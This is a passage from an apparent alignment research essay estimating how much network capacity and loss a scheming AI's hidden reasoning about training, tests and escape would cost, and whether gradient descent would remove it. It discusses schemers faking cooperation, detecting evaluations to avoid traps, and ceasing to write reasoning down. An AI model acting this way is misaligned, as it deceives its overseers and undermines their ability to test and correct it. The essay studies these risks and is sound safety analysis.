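A different kind of study also suggests that neurons aren't very crowded. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that explanations of a model's behaviour in terms of MLP neurons are as sparse as those in terms of the features found by sparse autoencoders. If each neuron took part in a large number of circuits, the explanations using neurons should need many more units.

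### What the count may miss

The count of 9,972 could be too low. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces their method identified as important for each token, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 nats. The original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training. The missing performance could come from many weak or rarely used circuits.

The method may also merge separate circuits. The researchers saw signs that some pieces did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. They describe a toy network in which eight circuits can look like a single piece.

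Circuits that are always active are particularly hard to count. The method found two pieces, active on at least 96% of tokens, that together direct attention to recent words. But in the discussion of *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, one of the researchers says the method would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if they were all active on every token. If a model checked for a chance to escape on every token, the count might therefore miss the circuits that did this.

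Even if the count is right, a small number of pieces could still use most of the weights, because each piece is large. A piece of an MLP matrix in this model has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, and a piece of an attention matrix has 1,536. The 9,972 pieces therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the matrices they make up contain 28 million weights.

The second layer seems to have spare capacity. Its attention matrices account for 386 of the pieces and its MLP for the other 462. Together the pieces contain about 2.4 million numbers, compared with the layer's 7.1 million weights. Too little training probably doesn't explain the difference, since the model trained on about 52 billion tokens, or nearly 800 per parameter.

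### The capacity that training can use

The four-layer model has 67 million parameters and seems to have a half-empty layer. The model that learned almost none of the biographies is about the same size, and the facts it left out needed only a ninth of its estimated storage. These findings are compatible if gradient descent can't use all the capacity that an architecture has.

Morris and colleagues' experiments show this gap directly. They trained the same small architecture for the same number of steps on datasets of different sizes, so the model saw each sequence fewer times when the dataset was larger. With 8 million random sequences, it stored about 45% fewer bits than with smaller datasets that also exceeded its capacity.

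Multilingual models have a similar gap. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a model's representation space needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages to keep the representations at full quality. A modest increase in width could therefore make room for many more languages. In practice, their quality still fell as languages were added, by an amount that depended on data and compute.

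Special training methods can use some of the capacity that ordinary training leaves empty. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored many models in a single set of weights and retrieved each one separately. They trained each model for thousands of steps without disturbing the others much. They describe this as using a network's "unrealized capacity".

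A language model can have a lot of unused theoretical capacity and still be short of capacity that training can use. The things it learns then compete for that usable capacity. The value of more capacity depends on how much the loss would fall if training had one more unit it could use. Larger models reach a lower loss on the same kind of web text, which suggests that this value is above zero.

The opportunity cost of extra reasoning therefore depends on which kind of capacity it uses. Gradient descent builds the circuits for this reasoning the same way it builds the task's circuits, so they probably take up space that the task could have used. They would then displace whatever the model barely had room for, such as a fact that comes up just often enough for the model to learn it. But if they formed in a half-empty layer and the task had no use for that space, they might displace nothing.

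## How much of the extra reasoning would need new capacity?

A schemer might use thousands of neurons to think about its training, but most of them could be neurons that it needs for its tasks anyway. The total capacity of a piece of reasoning is everything that is active while it runs, and its marginal capacity is the part that the network would not otherwise contain. The opportunity cost depends mainly on the marginal capacity.

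Suppose the reasoning uses 1,000 neurons in the imaginary trillion-parameter network, and 950 of them also help with planning and with recognising exam questions. The reasoning uses about 18 million parameters in total, but its marginal capacity is only the other 50 neurons, or about 900,000 parameters.

Sharing neurons reduces the number of weights an extra circuit needs but barely reduces interference. In the network with 2,000 circuits, an extra always-on circuit that shares neurons adds about 0.002 to the noise variance, nearly all because one more circuit is active. Keeping an existing circuit active on every input raises the noise variance by almost the same amount.

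A shared circuit may also already be in use. If a planning circuit is working out a route to the gold coins, it can't plan a takeover at the same token without mixing up the two plans. The extra reasoning has to happen at another token or in a second copy of the circuit.

### Pointing at concepts the model already has

An honest assistant and a schemer both have to understand honesty, tests and reward. Carlsmith therefore compares goals by how much they add to a network that already has a good world model (stored knowledge of how things work). In the simplest picture, the network stores a list of concepts, and its goal is a pointer to one of them.

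Carlsmith's upper bound of 50 bits, for a pointer to one of 2^50 concepts, would take 50 parameters at one bit per parameter. Experiments on memorisation suggest that networks store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, in which case the pointer would take only 13 to 25 parameters. 2^50 is also a very generous number of concepts, about a thousand times the number of parameters in the network. A pointer to one of 10,000 concepts needs only 14 bits.

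Simpler concepts might have shorter pointers. In Carlsmith's example, "pleasure" is item 15 on the list and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, is item 125,355. These numbers take 4 and 17 binary digits, so the simpler goal needs 13 fewer bits. Carlsmith doubts that networks store concepts this way, but he expects the difference in real networks to be very small too. His reason is that training may reuse the parameters that already represent a concept to make that concept a goal.

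The bound covers only the choice of goal. The model also needs circuits that work out how to achieve the goal. A model trained on long tasks already has general planning circuits, but it may still need new connections between those circuits and its knowledge of training.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a case in which the feature already existed but the connection did not. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model made from it by further training. The reasoning model often backtracks, meaning it breaks off a line of thought, writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach.

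Ward and colleagues ran both models on the same reasoning texts and recorded their activations just before backtracking began. They used the original model's activations to compute a direction associated with backtracking. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's residual stream made it backtrack more, but adding it to the original model had no such effect. Further training apparently built new circuitry that uses a feature the original model already had. The study covers only one reasoning model, and this direction explains only part of its backtracking.

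### Storing a conclusion instead of deriving it again

A model can also save capacity by caching, which means storing a result instead of working it out again. Suppose a model reasons from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. When this leads to a rewarded action, gradient descent strengthens the weights that contributed, including any that lead directly from recognising a task to doing it well. After many episodes, the direct connection might be enough to produce the action without the reasoning. The effort of reaching the conclusion is then spread over the whole training run, and only the stored conclusion continues to take up capacity.

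Storing the conclusion could take little space. If the network stores it as a constant vector that it adds to the stream, it needs one number per dimension, or 9,100 numbers in the example network. That is half the number of weights in one neuron. A derivation with 55 neurons of its own would need about 110 times as many numbers. But Carlsmith points out that a stored conclusion may take up the same kind of space as a goal, in which case it would offset some of the space a schemer saves by having a simpler goal.

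Caching helps much less with repeated checks for a chance to escape, because the answer can change. A model could store a rule for recognising opportunities, but it would still have to compare new inputs with that rule.

Carlsmith also objects that, with caching, gradient descent might keep the stored conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. Suppose a model collects gold coins so that it can make paperclips later. Once it has a direct habit of doing whatever training rewards, it collects the coins just as well without the paperclip goal. If that goal takes up useful capacity, a network without it could perform slightly better. The result would be a model that seeks reward for its own sake, which Redwood Research describes as a simple goal that needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning.

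Caching therefore reduces the reasoning that scheming requires, but it also removes one of the training pressures that would preserve the schemer's goal. The goal could survive if the model still used it in unfamiliar situations that the stored conclusion didn't cover, or if dropping it would free too little capacity to affect training. The model could instead derive the conclusion each time it needed it, as part of its ordinary planning. It would then keep using the goal, but it would also have to keep the connections that the derivation requires.

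### Writing the reasoning out

A chain of ten inferences within one forward pass needs suitable circuits in successive layers. If the model writes its reasoning down, it can spread the steps over many tokens, using the same layers again for each token and reading its earlier conclusions from the text. It then needs only a general ability to take the next step in an argument, which a reasoning model already has.

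Written reasoning mostly takes up output length instead of shared capacity. At two operations per parameter, a dense model with a trillion parameters performs about 2 trillion operations per token. Fifty tokens of reasoning about training would make a 5,000-token answer 1% longer and take about 100 trillion operations. They would reduce the reward only if training limited or penalised length, or if they distracted the model from its task. Written plans are also easier for developers to notice. Carlsmith suggests that developers could make scheming harder by requiring models to plan in readable text or by limiting their computing time, as long as this doesn't make the models much less useful.

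In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied a related kind of written reasoning called metagaming, which they define as reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the task's scenario. During a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming in general also became more common on difficult engineering tasks.

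Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In a test that pushes the model to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so thoughts about oversight must have replaced other text. The researchers regard metagaming as "convergently useful", meaning that many kinds of training may favour it because it helps models get reward. To the extent that it helps, it isn't extra reasoning. However, they measured it in evaluations, not in the training tasks, and a model can think about its grader without having a long-term goal.

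A model may also stop writing out its reasoning. In the same log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses late in this training to 2.7% in the released model, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model now behaves well for better reasons or has just stopped writing its reasons down. If it still does the same reasoning without writing it down, that reasoning again competes for capacity inside the forward pass.

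### What very small adapters show

Experiments with small adapters show how few new parameters can change a model's behaviour. A LoRA adapter freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. In a rank-1 adapter, both are single vectors, so the adapter reads from one direction and writes to one direction. In the example network, such an adapter on the output matrix of one MLP has 36,400 + 9,100 = 45,500 parameters.

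| Addition to the example network | Parameters | Equivalent in neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to an existing concept (upper bound) | 50 | 0.003 |
| Constant vector added to the stream | 9,100 | 0.5 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one MLP output matrix | 45,500 | 2.5 |
| Derivation with 55 neurons of its own | 1 million | 55 |

In 2025, Turner and colleagues showed that a single rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. They tested the model on eight harmless questions, sampling 50 answers to each.

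Some of Rao and colleagues' other results depended on superficial features of the data. Training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to undo the misalignment and even protect the model against further harmful training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. An adapter this small can change behaviour broadly, but perhaps partly by changing the style of the answers.

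Reinforcement learning can work with far smaller changes. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed TinyLoRA, which replaces W with

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. The P matrices are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which all the layers can share. Training 13 of these numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%. On six maths benchmarks, training 196 numbers produced 87% of the average improvement from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

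Training on written solutions was much less efficient and reached only 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution makes the model store many irrelevant details, while a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same method to compress a learned update to as little as one number.

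One explanation is that the models already had the necessary knowledge and mainly learned to write longer solutions. Larger models needed fewer new parameters, as we would expect if they had more skills to draw on. But all the tasks were mathematical, Qwen models may have seen similar problems before, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to perform as well.

Experiments with steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to a model's activations, support this explanation. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained such vectors by reinforcement learning and obtained much of the improvement that full training brings. The last layer's vector acted mostly on the first word of the answer, making words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. This helped the model begin a worked solution, which existing circuits could then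 continue. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that such vectors can match full training on standard maths benchmarks, but cautions that other tasks may need capacity that vectors don't provide.

These experiments measure the size of the change to the model, not the computation it triggers. The 13 parameters lead the model to write a solution in which every token uses billions of existing parameters. If the circuits this solution uses already existed for other tasks, the extra reasoning needs little new capacity, but the circuits still cause interference whenever they run. An adapter is also added to a finished model, so its size doesn't show what the circuits it relies on displaced when the model first learned them.

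Even behaviour that depends on the situation may need very little new capacity. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with larger adapters and found that many of them did little more than add a constant vector. In one task, the model had to choose risky options if a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Adding a single vector, whether or not the trigger was present, was enough for nearly perfect accuracy on new examples.

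The vector contains no information about whether the trigger is present, so the original model's circuits must detect it. When Wang and colleagues restored the attention queries the model had used without the vector, the trigger stopped working, which suggests existing attention circuits were detecting it. A schemer might similarly need few new parameters to act on a situation it already recognises. However, recognising a real chance to escape is much harder than detecting a trigger, and none of these experiments tested anything comparable.

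Pretraining may have supplied some of the planning as well. Human writing describes many spies, poker players and employees who hide their intentions. Predicting what they will do requires some grasp of how a hidden goal leads to cooperative behaviour. A schemer could reuse the circuits for this, but it would have to connect them to its own goal and situation.

### Do ordinary tasks already require models to recognise tests?

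A schemer has to know when humans might be testing it, and language models already represent something close to this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, in which the prompts in each pair differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluation. They averaged the differences in activations between paired prompts to get a direction, which they used to score other prompts.

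In every model, the direction at the best layer separated real conversations from honesty-benchmark prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. This means that, given a random prompt of each kind, the direction ranks them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the Olmo 3 models, Heidari and colleagues also tested earlier stages of training. The distinction was present after pretraining, became clearer when the models learned from example responses, and then remained stable.

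*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that models learn to make this distinction without explicit training. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability grows stronger with model size, so a larger model may have more of what a schemer would need.

However, the models may only be recognising what a benchmark question looks like. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to tell benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. When she rewrote ordinary requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as evaluations. It detected none of the evaluation prompts written as casual conversation.

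A second classifier, trained on both formats in both contexts, made this mistake on only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and correctly classified all the casual evaluation prompts. The activations therefore contain some information beyond format, but it may not be about evaluation. The casual evaluation prompts came from a different dataset than the user requests, so the classifier could have learned to tell the datasets apart.

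Recognising a text's format helps a model predict the next token, which is often a letter after a multiple-choice question and often the start of a calculation after a maths problem. Representing these formats is therefore useful even for a model that never reasons about whether it is being tested. A schemer could use the same features to recognise obvious tests with almost no extra parameters.

Ordinary training can also encourage models to think explicitly about being tested. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) sampled eight responses to each of 444 safety prompts from checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter model. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the reasoning texts mentioned a possible evaluation. The share was much higher after training on example responses, and 21% of the examples for a set of safety prompts contained such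 remarks themselves. The share fell when the model learned from comparisons between responses, then rose by about half during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

This last increase suggests that thinking about evaluation can grow without training aimed at it. But the developers hadn't released the responses from this stage, so Bharadwaj and Kirk couldn't check whether these thoughts helped the model get reward.

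Such thoughts are rare in everyday use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with its internal coding agents and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses. If the underlying circuits were active as rarely, they would cause very little interference. But these figures cover only what models write. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relationship between how strongly a model represented an evaluation and whether it mentioned one, so the internal features could be active much more often.

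The features a model learns from ordinary tasks may also fail to distinguish realistic tests from real use, which a schemer would have to do to avoid traps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness 100 to 1,000 times more often in traditional alignment tests than in real use. In simulations of real use, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, so the model seems to have detected little difference. A user's question usually needs the same answer in a simulation as in real use, so training on ordinary tasks does little to develop circuits that could tell them apart.

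## How large is the cost when measured in loss?

Extra reasoning could take up a few dozen parameters, if it only needs a pointer to an existing concept, or a whole layer, if the task's computation can't continue until the reasoning is done. To convert these amounts into loss, we need to know how much loss rises as capacity falls. Researchers have estimated this indirectly through scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many models of different sizes.

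### The value of a parameter

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

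If extra reasoning takes up a fraction f of the parameters, the task has (1 − f)N left. This multiplies the size term by (1 − f)^(−α), which is about 1 + αf when f is small. The loss therefore rises by about

α(A/N^α)f.

The 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, which came out of this work, has a size term of about 0.083 nats. Multiplying by 0.34 gives 0.028 nats, so losing 0.1% of the parameters raises the loss by about 0.000028 nats per token, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 49.9986%. Losing a millionth of them raises it by 0.000000028 nats. These two fractions match Carlsmith's guesses for a schemer's decision to perform well and for the saving from a simpler goal, respectively.

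Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later corrected the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their value for β is 0.37 instead of 0.28, but A and α, the only constants that affect this estimate, changed little. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the same data and gets a similar result, but reports that more flexible statistical methods describe the data better than this formula does.

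A newer fit uses different models. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, trained 134 combinations of model size and data, with up to 4.9 billion parameters. They argue that the usual formula wrongly treats size and data as independent, and propose

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

instead. In their main fit, k is about 0.31. When k is below 1, a parameter becomes more valuable as the amount of training text grows.

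| Fit | Cost of losing 0.1% of 70 billion parameters, in nats per token |
|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.000028 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.000028 |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws* | 0.000028 |
| Videau and colleagues, original formula | 0.000035 |
| Videau and colleagues, new formula, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.00004 |
| Videau and colleagues, new formula, 14 trillion tokens | 0.00007 |

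The close agreement in the first three rows is weak evidence, because all three fits use the same experiments. A model with 70 billion parameters is also larger than any used in these fits. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows how uncertain such extrapolations can be. For each of four published sets of training runs, it presents formulas that fit the data at least as well as the formula found by the standard procedure. But far beyond the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

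Losing 0.1% of the parameters would raise the loss only slightly, even if the constants were badly wrong. If the model's limited size accounted for a whole nat of loss and α were 1, the loss would rise by only 0.001 nats.

The estimate also depends on several assumptions about the reasoning:

- It shares no capacity with the task.
- Training could have used that capacity for the task.
- The rest of the network performs the task as well as a separately trained network of that smaller size would.
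- The reasoning runs alongside the task, so the task doesn't have to wait.
- The average loss on ordinary text is the right measure of performance.

The first two assumptions could make the estimate too high. The last three could make it too low.

Videau and colleagues show that when developers divide their compute optimally between size and data, a 1% increase in either lowers the loss by the same amount. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla was close to this optimum. Having 0.1% fewer parameters would therefore have raised its loss about as much as having 0.1% less training text, or 1.4 billion fewer tokens out of 1.4 trillion. This fits Carlsmith's remark that such effects could easily be obscured by other factors, such as how early developers stop training.

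### The value of a dimension

A parameter count doesn't directly measure how much of the residual stream reasoning takes up. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* relates loss to the number of dimensions, m. The typical squared overlap between features is about 1/m, so if overlap causes most of the loss, the loss should also fall as 1/m.

The researchers tested this in small networks that had to compress and then recover a list of up to 10,240 features. They varied the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay, including a negative setting that pushed each feature's vector towards length 1. When nearly all features had a direction, the loss fell roughly as 1/m. In the largest experiments, the fitted exponents were 0.89, 1.0 and 1.01 for three very different patterns of feature frequency.

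When the networks represented only the most common features, the loss depended on how often the ignored features appeared. With one fewer dimension, such a network would drop one more feature, and its loss would increase by an amount that depends on how often that feature appears.

Language models seem to be closer to the first case. Their vocabularies have many more tokens than their streams have dimensions, yet every token has a vector of substantial length in the unembedding. The researchers tested models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Across four collections of text, the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04).

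With this exponent, losing one of m dimensions raises the width-limited loss by a fraction of about 0.91/m. For a stream with 10,000 dimensions, the increase is about 0.0091%.

The evidence for applying this rule to language models is limited. The fit has 18 parameters, including a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. Wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, so the exponent doesn't isolate the effect of width. The study examined superposition only in the unembedding, treating tokens as features, so it is weak evidence about the features a schemer would use in the middle layers.

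Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate width from depth with the formula

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀,

where ℓ is the number of layers. Using the Chinchilla experiments, they estimate c_m at 381 and c_ℓ at 2.98. A network with 10,000 dimensions then has a width-limited loss of about 0.038 nats, and losing one dimension costs about 0.0000038 nats. Their estimate of c_m from the Pythia models is 539, which raises the cost to 0.0000054 nats.

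The parameter formula gives a similar answer. A network with 10,000 dimensions and 80 layers has about 96 billion parameters, and making it one dimension narrower removes 0.02% of them. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the predicted increase in loss is 0.0000051 nats. Both calculations probably overstate how much using one direction in the stream raises the loss, because narrower models also have fewer neurons.

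An always-on feature could raise the loss much more if it had to share its dimensions than if it had its own. In the toy networks, the loss was roughly proportional to the average number of active features. If about 100 features are active at a time, one more always-on feature would raise the width-limited loss by about 1%, or 0.0004 nats. That is about 100 times the increase from giving it its own dimension. A feature active on one token in 1,000 would add only about 0.0000004 nats by sharing.

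### The share of the network that reasoning occupies

Nobody knows how much capacity a schemer's reasoning would need, but a rough estimate can start from the number of layers it spans and the share of each layer it uses. If it takes up 1% of the neurons and attention weights in 10% of the layers, it uses 0.1% of the network. In a network with 80 layers and 40,000 neurons per layer, this would include 400 neurons in each of eight layers, or 3,200 in total.

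Applying Hoffmann and colleagues' constants to a 70-billion-parameter model gives these costs:

| Share of each layer's width | Share of the layers | Share of the network | Cost in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.0000028 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.000028 |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 0.00029 |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 0.003 |

If the reasoning also needed ten dimensions of the stream reserved for it throughout the network, this would add about 0.00004 nats to the loss, more than the increase in the second row. Reserving dimensions for intermediate results could therefore raise the loss as much as using neurons to compute them, especially if many of these results are always active.

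### Comparison with differences between random seeds

The random seed, which determines the initial weights and usually the order of the data, affects the final loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this effect in groups of five models, each with 300 million parameters and trained on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 nats when both the initial weights and the data order varied, and almost as large when only one of them varied.

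By the parameter formula, losing 0.1% of a model this small would raise the loss by about 0.00018 nats. The standard deviation of final loss across training runs is about 45 times larger. To measure an increase this small by comparing final losses, researchers would need roughly 16,000 training runs with the reasoning and 16,000 without it, which would make the average difference about twice its standard error.

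*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also reports large differences between repeated runs of a 124-million-parameter model. The smoothed losses of two runs differed by an average of about 0.011 to 0.016 nats over training, depending on whether the initial weights or the data order varied.

Careful experiments can detect smaller differences in loss, but not increases as small as these. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) compares training methods using three seeds for nearly every setting. For one method, the results rule out an improvement larger than 0.0046 nats at 360 million parameters and 0.0025 nats at 3.1 billion. The second figure is about 30 times the increase in loss from making a 3.1-billion-parameter model 0.1% smaller. The study's most precise limit, 0.0003 nats, is also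 larger than that increase.

The costs in this section are estimated from the slopes of fitted curves, not measured directly. Besiroglu and colleagues could read the original losses from the graph only to within about 0.01 nats, which is hundreds of times the estimated cost for Chinchilla. A cost this small could still have a consistent effect on training, because gradient descent doesn't compare the final losses of separate runs.

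### How the cost changes with model size

As models grow, the cost falls slowly if the reasoning always takes up the same share of the network. It falls much faster if the reasoning needs a fixed number of parameters. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the costs in nats per token are:

| Model size | Reasoning that uses 0.1% of the parameters | Reasoning that uses 1 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
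| 1 billion | 0.00012 | 0.00012 |
| 70 billion | 0.000028 | 0.0000004 |
| 1 trillion | 0.000011 | 0.00000001 |

Using a fixed share of a network for extra reasoning raises loss about 2.2 times (10^0.34) less in a model ten times larger. Using a fixed number of parameters raises loss about 22 times less, because those parameters are also a tenth as large a share of the network. This is similar to Gu and colleagues' finding that each bit of capacity is worth about 14 times less in a model ten times larger.

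Larger models might also do more extra reasoning, such as examining each situation more carefully for traps. For its effect on the average loss to stay the same between 70 billion and 1 trillion parameters, this reasoning would have to grow about 35-fold, while the model grows only about 14-fold. If the reasoning grows more slowly than that, the effect will be smaller in larger models.

### Serial steps that the task has to wait for

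Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1% could be far too low if reasoning delays the task. That figure corresponds to one idle layer in a network with 1,000 layers, but one layer is 1.25% of a network with 80 layers.

In Liu and Gore's formula, losing one layer out of 80 raises the loss by about 0.0005 nats, more than 100 times the increase from losing one dimension out of 10,000. If the task could not start until after ten layers, the increase would be about 0.005 nats. That is close to the variation between seeds in the 300-million-parameter models, and about 190 times the increase from losing 0.1% of Chinchilla's parameters. The estimate from the Pythia models is more than twice as high.

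Average loss may understate the value of depth for some tasks. Liu and Gore argue that most layers make similar small corrections and that adding layers helps mainly by averaging out errors. If so, ordinary text rarely requires a long chain of dependent steps, and a layer's average value is a poor guide to its value on tasks that require one.

Suppose a network has 80 layers, each able to perform one step of a calculation that takes 80 dependent steps. If the network uses its first layer to decide whether to cooperate, only 79 layers remain, and it can't finish the calculation in one forward pass. If such calculations affect one token in a million and the loss on each rises by 3 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.000003 nats, even though the model has lost this ability. The model could avoid this limit by writing out the steps.

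There is some evidence that average loss can hide differences in ability. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* reports that models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, had benchmark scores that varied widely with the random seed, while their perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on Wikipedia text was relatively stable. Some of the variation in scores may be benchmark noise, so the result doesn't show that a small reduction in capacity would have a similar effect.

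### Decisive tokens and rare successes

The added loss could also be concentrated in a few important tokens. An average increase of 0.000028 nats per token could come from an increase of 2.8 nats on one token in 100,000 and none on the rest. An increase of 2.8 nats would reduce a 90% probability of the right token to about 5%. If that token is crucial to a proof or to whether a program runs, the model will usually fail.

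Trained networks often differ more on rare cases than on common ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models trained with different seeds. The models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the", than on rare tokens and content words. The study doesn't concern extra reasoning, but if this reasoning displaces the least valuable things a model has learned, its cost would probably also fall mainly on rare cases.

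In reinforcement learning, an increase in loss of 0.000028 nats per token adds up to 0.14 nats over a 5,000-token solution. If the whole increase comes from the choices that determine success, the model's chance of success falls by 13%. The fall would be smaller if some of the increase came from choices that affect only the wording.

This matters most when success is rare, because the model can't learn from successful attempts until it makes some. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, a single parameter sets the log-odds of success, and training follows the gradient of expected reward. The probability of success, p, then grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². If p starts small, the time until success becomes common is roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting value. Reducing that value by 13% would lengthen the wait by about 15%.

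The effect is much larger if the added loss falls on a single decisive token. Suppose a model normally solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and extra reasoning raises its loss on that token by 2.8 nats. It would then succeed about once in 170,000 attempts. In a training run with 50,000 attempts, the original model would almost certainly succeed at least once, while the model with extra reasoning would have only about a 25% chance. Giving the models easier problems first could reduce this difference, since both would have successes to learn from.

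## Would training remove reasoning that costs so little?

Training could remove extra reasoning even if it raises the loss by far less than the difference between two random seeds, because a tiny push at each step can add up over hundreds of thousands of steps.

### How a small push adds up

The noise in this push comes from the choice of text in each batch. Differences between seeds don't add to it, because each gradient is computed for a single network.

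Suppose x is the strength of the extra reasoning, from 1 (fully present) to 0 (gone), and the reasoning adds cx to the average loss. Gradient descent then lowers x by ηc per step, where η is the learning rate. Each batch also adds a random error of typical size ησ, where σ is the typical size of the noise in the gradient. After n steps, the steady decrease totals ηcn, but the random errors partly cancel and total only about ησ√n. The decrease exceeds the random error once n is greater than (σ/c)².

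To estimate σ roughly, suppose removing the reasoning would change the loss on a typical token by 0.1 nats, sometimes up and sometimes down. The average over a batch of 3 million independent tokens would then have an error of 0.1/√3,000,000, or about 0.00006 nats. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would make about 470,000 such batches.

| What the reasoning takes up | Cost in nats per token | Steps until the push overtakes the noise |
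|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.000028 | 4 |
| 0.01% of the same model | 0.0000028 | 430 |
| 1 million parameters in the same model | 0.0000004 | 21,000 |
| 1 million parameters in a trillion-parameter model | 0.00000001 | 33 million |

Tokens from the same passage aren't independent, so the real noise would be larger. If σ were ten times as large, each step count would be 100 times as large, but the first two would still fit into the run.

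The push also has to cover the distance from 1 to 0. If training needed 100,000 steps to remove reasoning that raises the loss by 0.000028 nats, it would need 7 million steps at the same learning rate to remove reasoning that raises it by 0.0000004 nats. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. This can speed up the removal, but it scales the noise by the same factor as the push.

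An ideal Bayesian learner would respond to even the smallest loss increase in the table, because it compares models by the total probability they gave to the data. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, an advantage of 0.000028 nats per token adds up to 39 million nats, which would outweigh any plausible saving from a simpler goal. It is unclear how closely gradient descent approaches this ideal.

Reinforcement learning gets much less information from each attempt, often a single reward for thousands of tokens. Suppose a model succeeds in 50% of attempts without some piece of written reasoning and 49.9% with it. If half the attempts contain the reasoning, it takes about a million attempts for the random error in the measured difference to shrink to the size of the difference itself. If only 1% contain it, it takes about 25 million.

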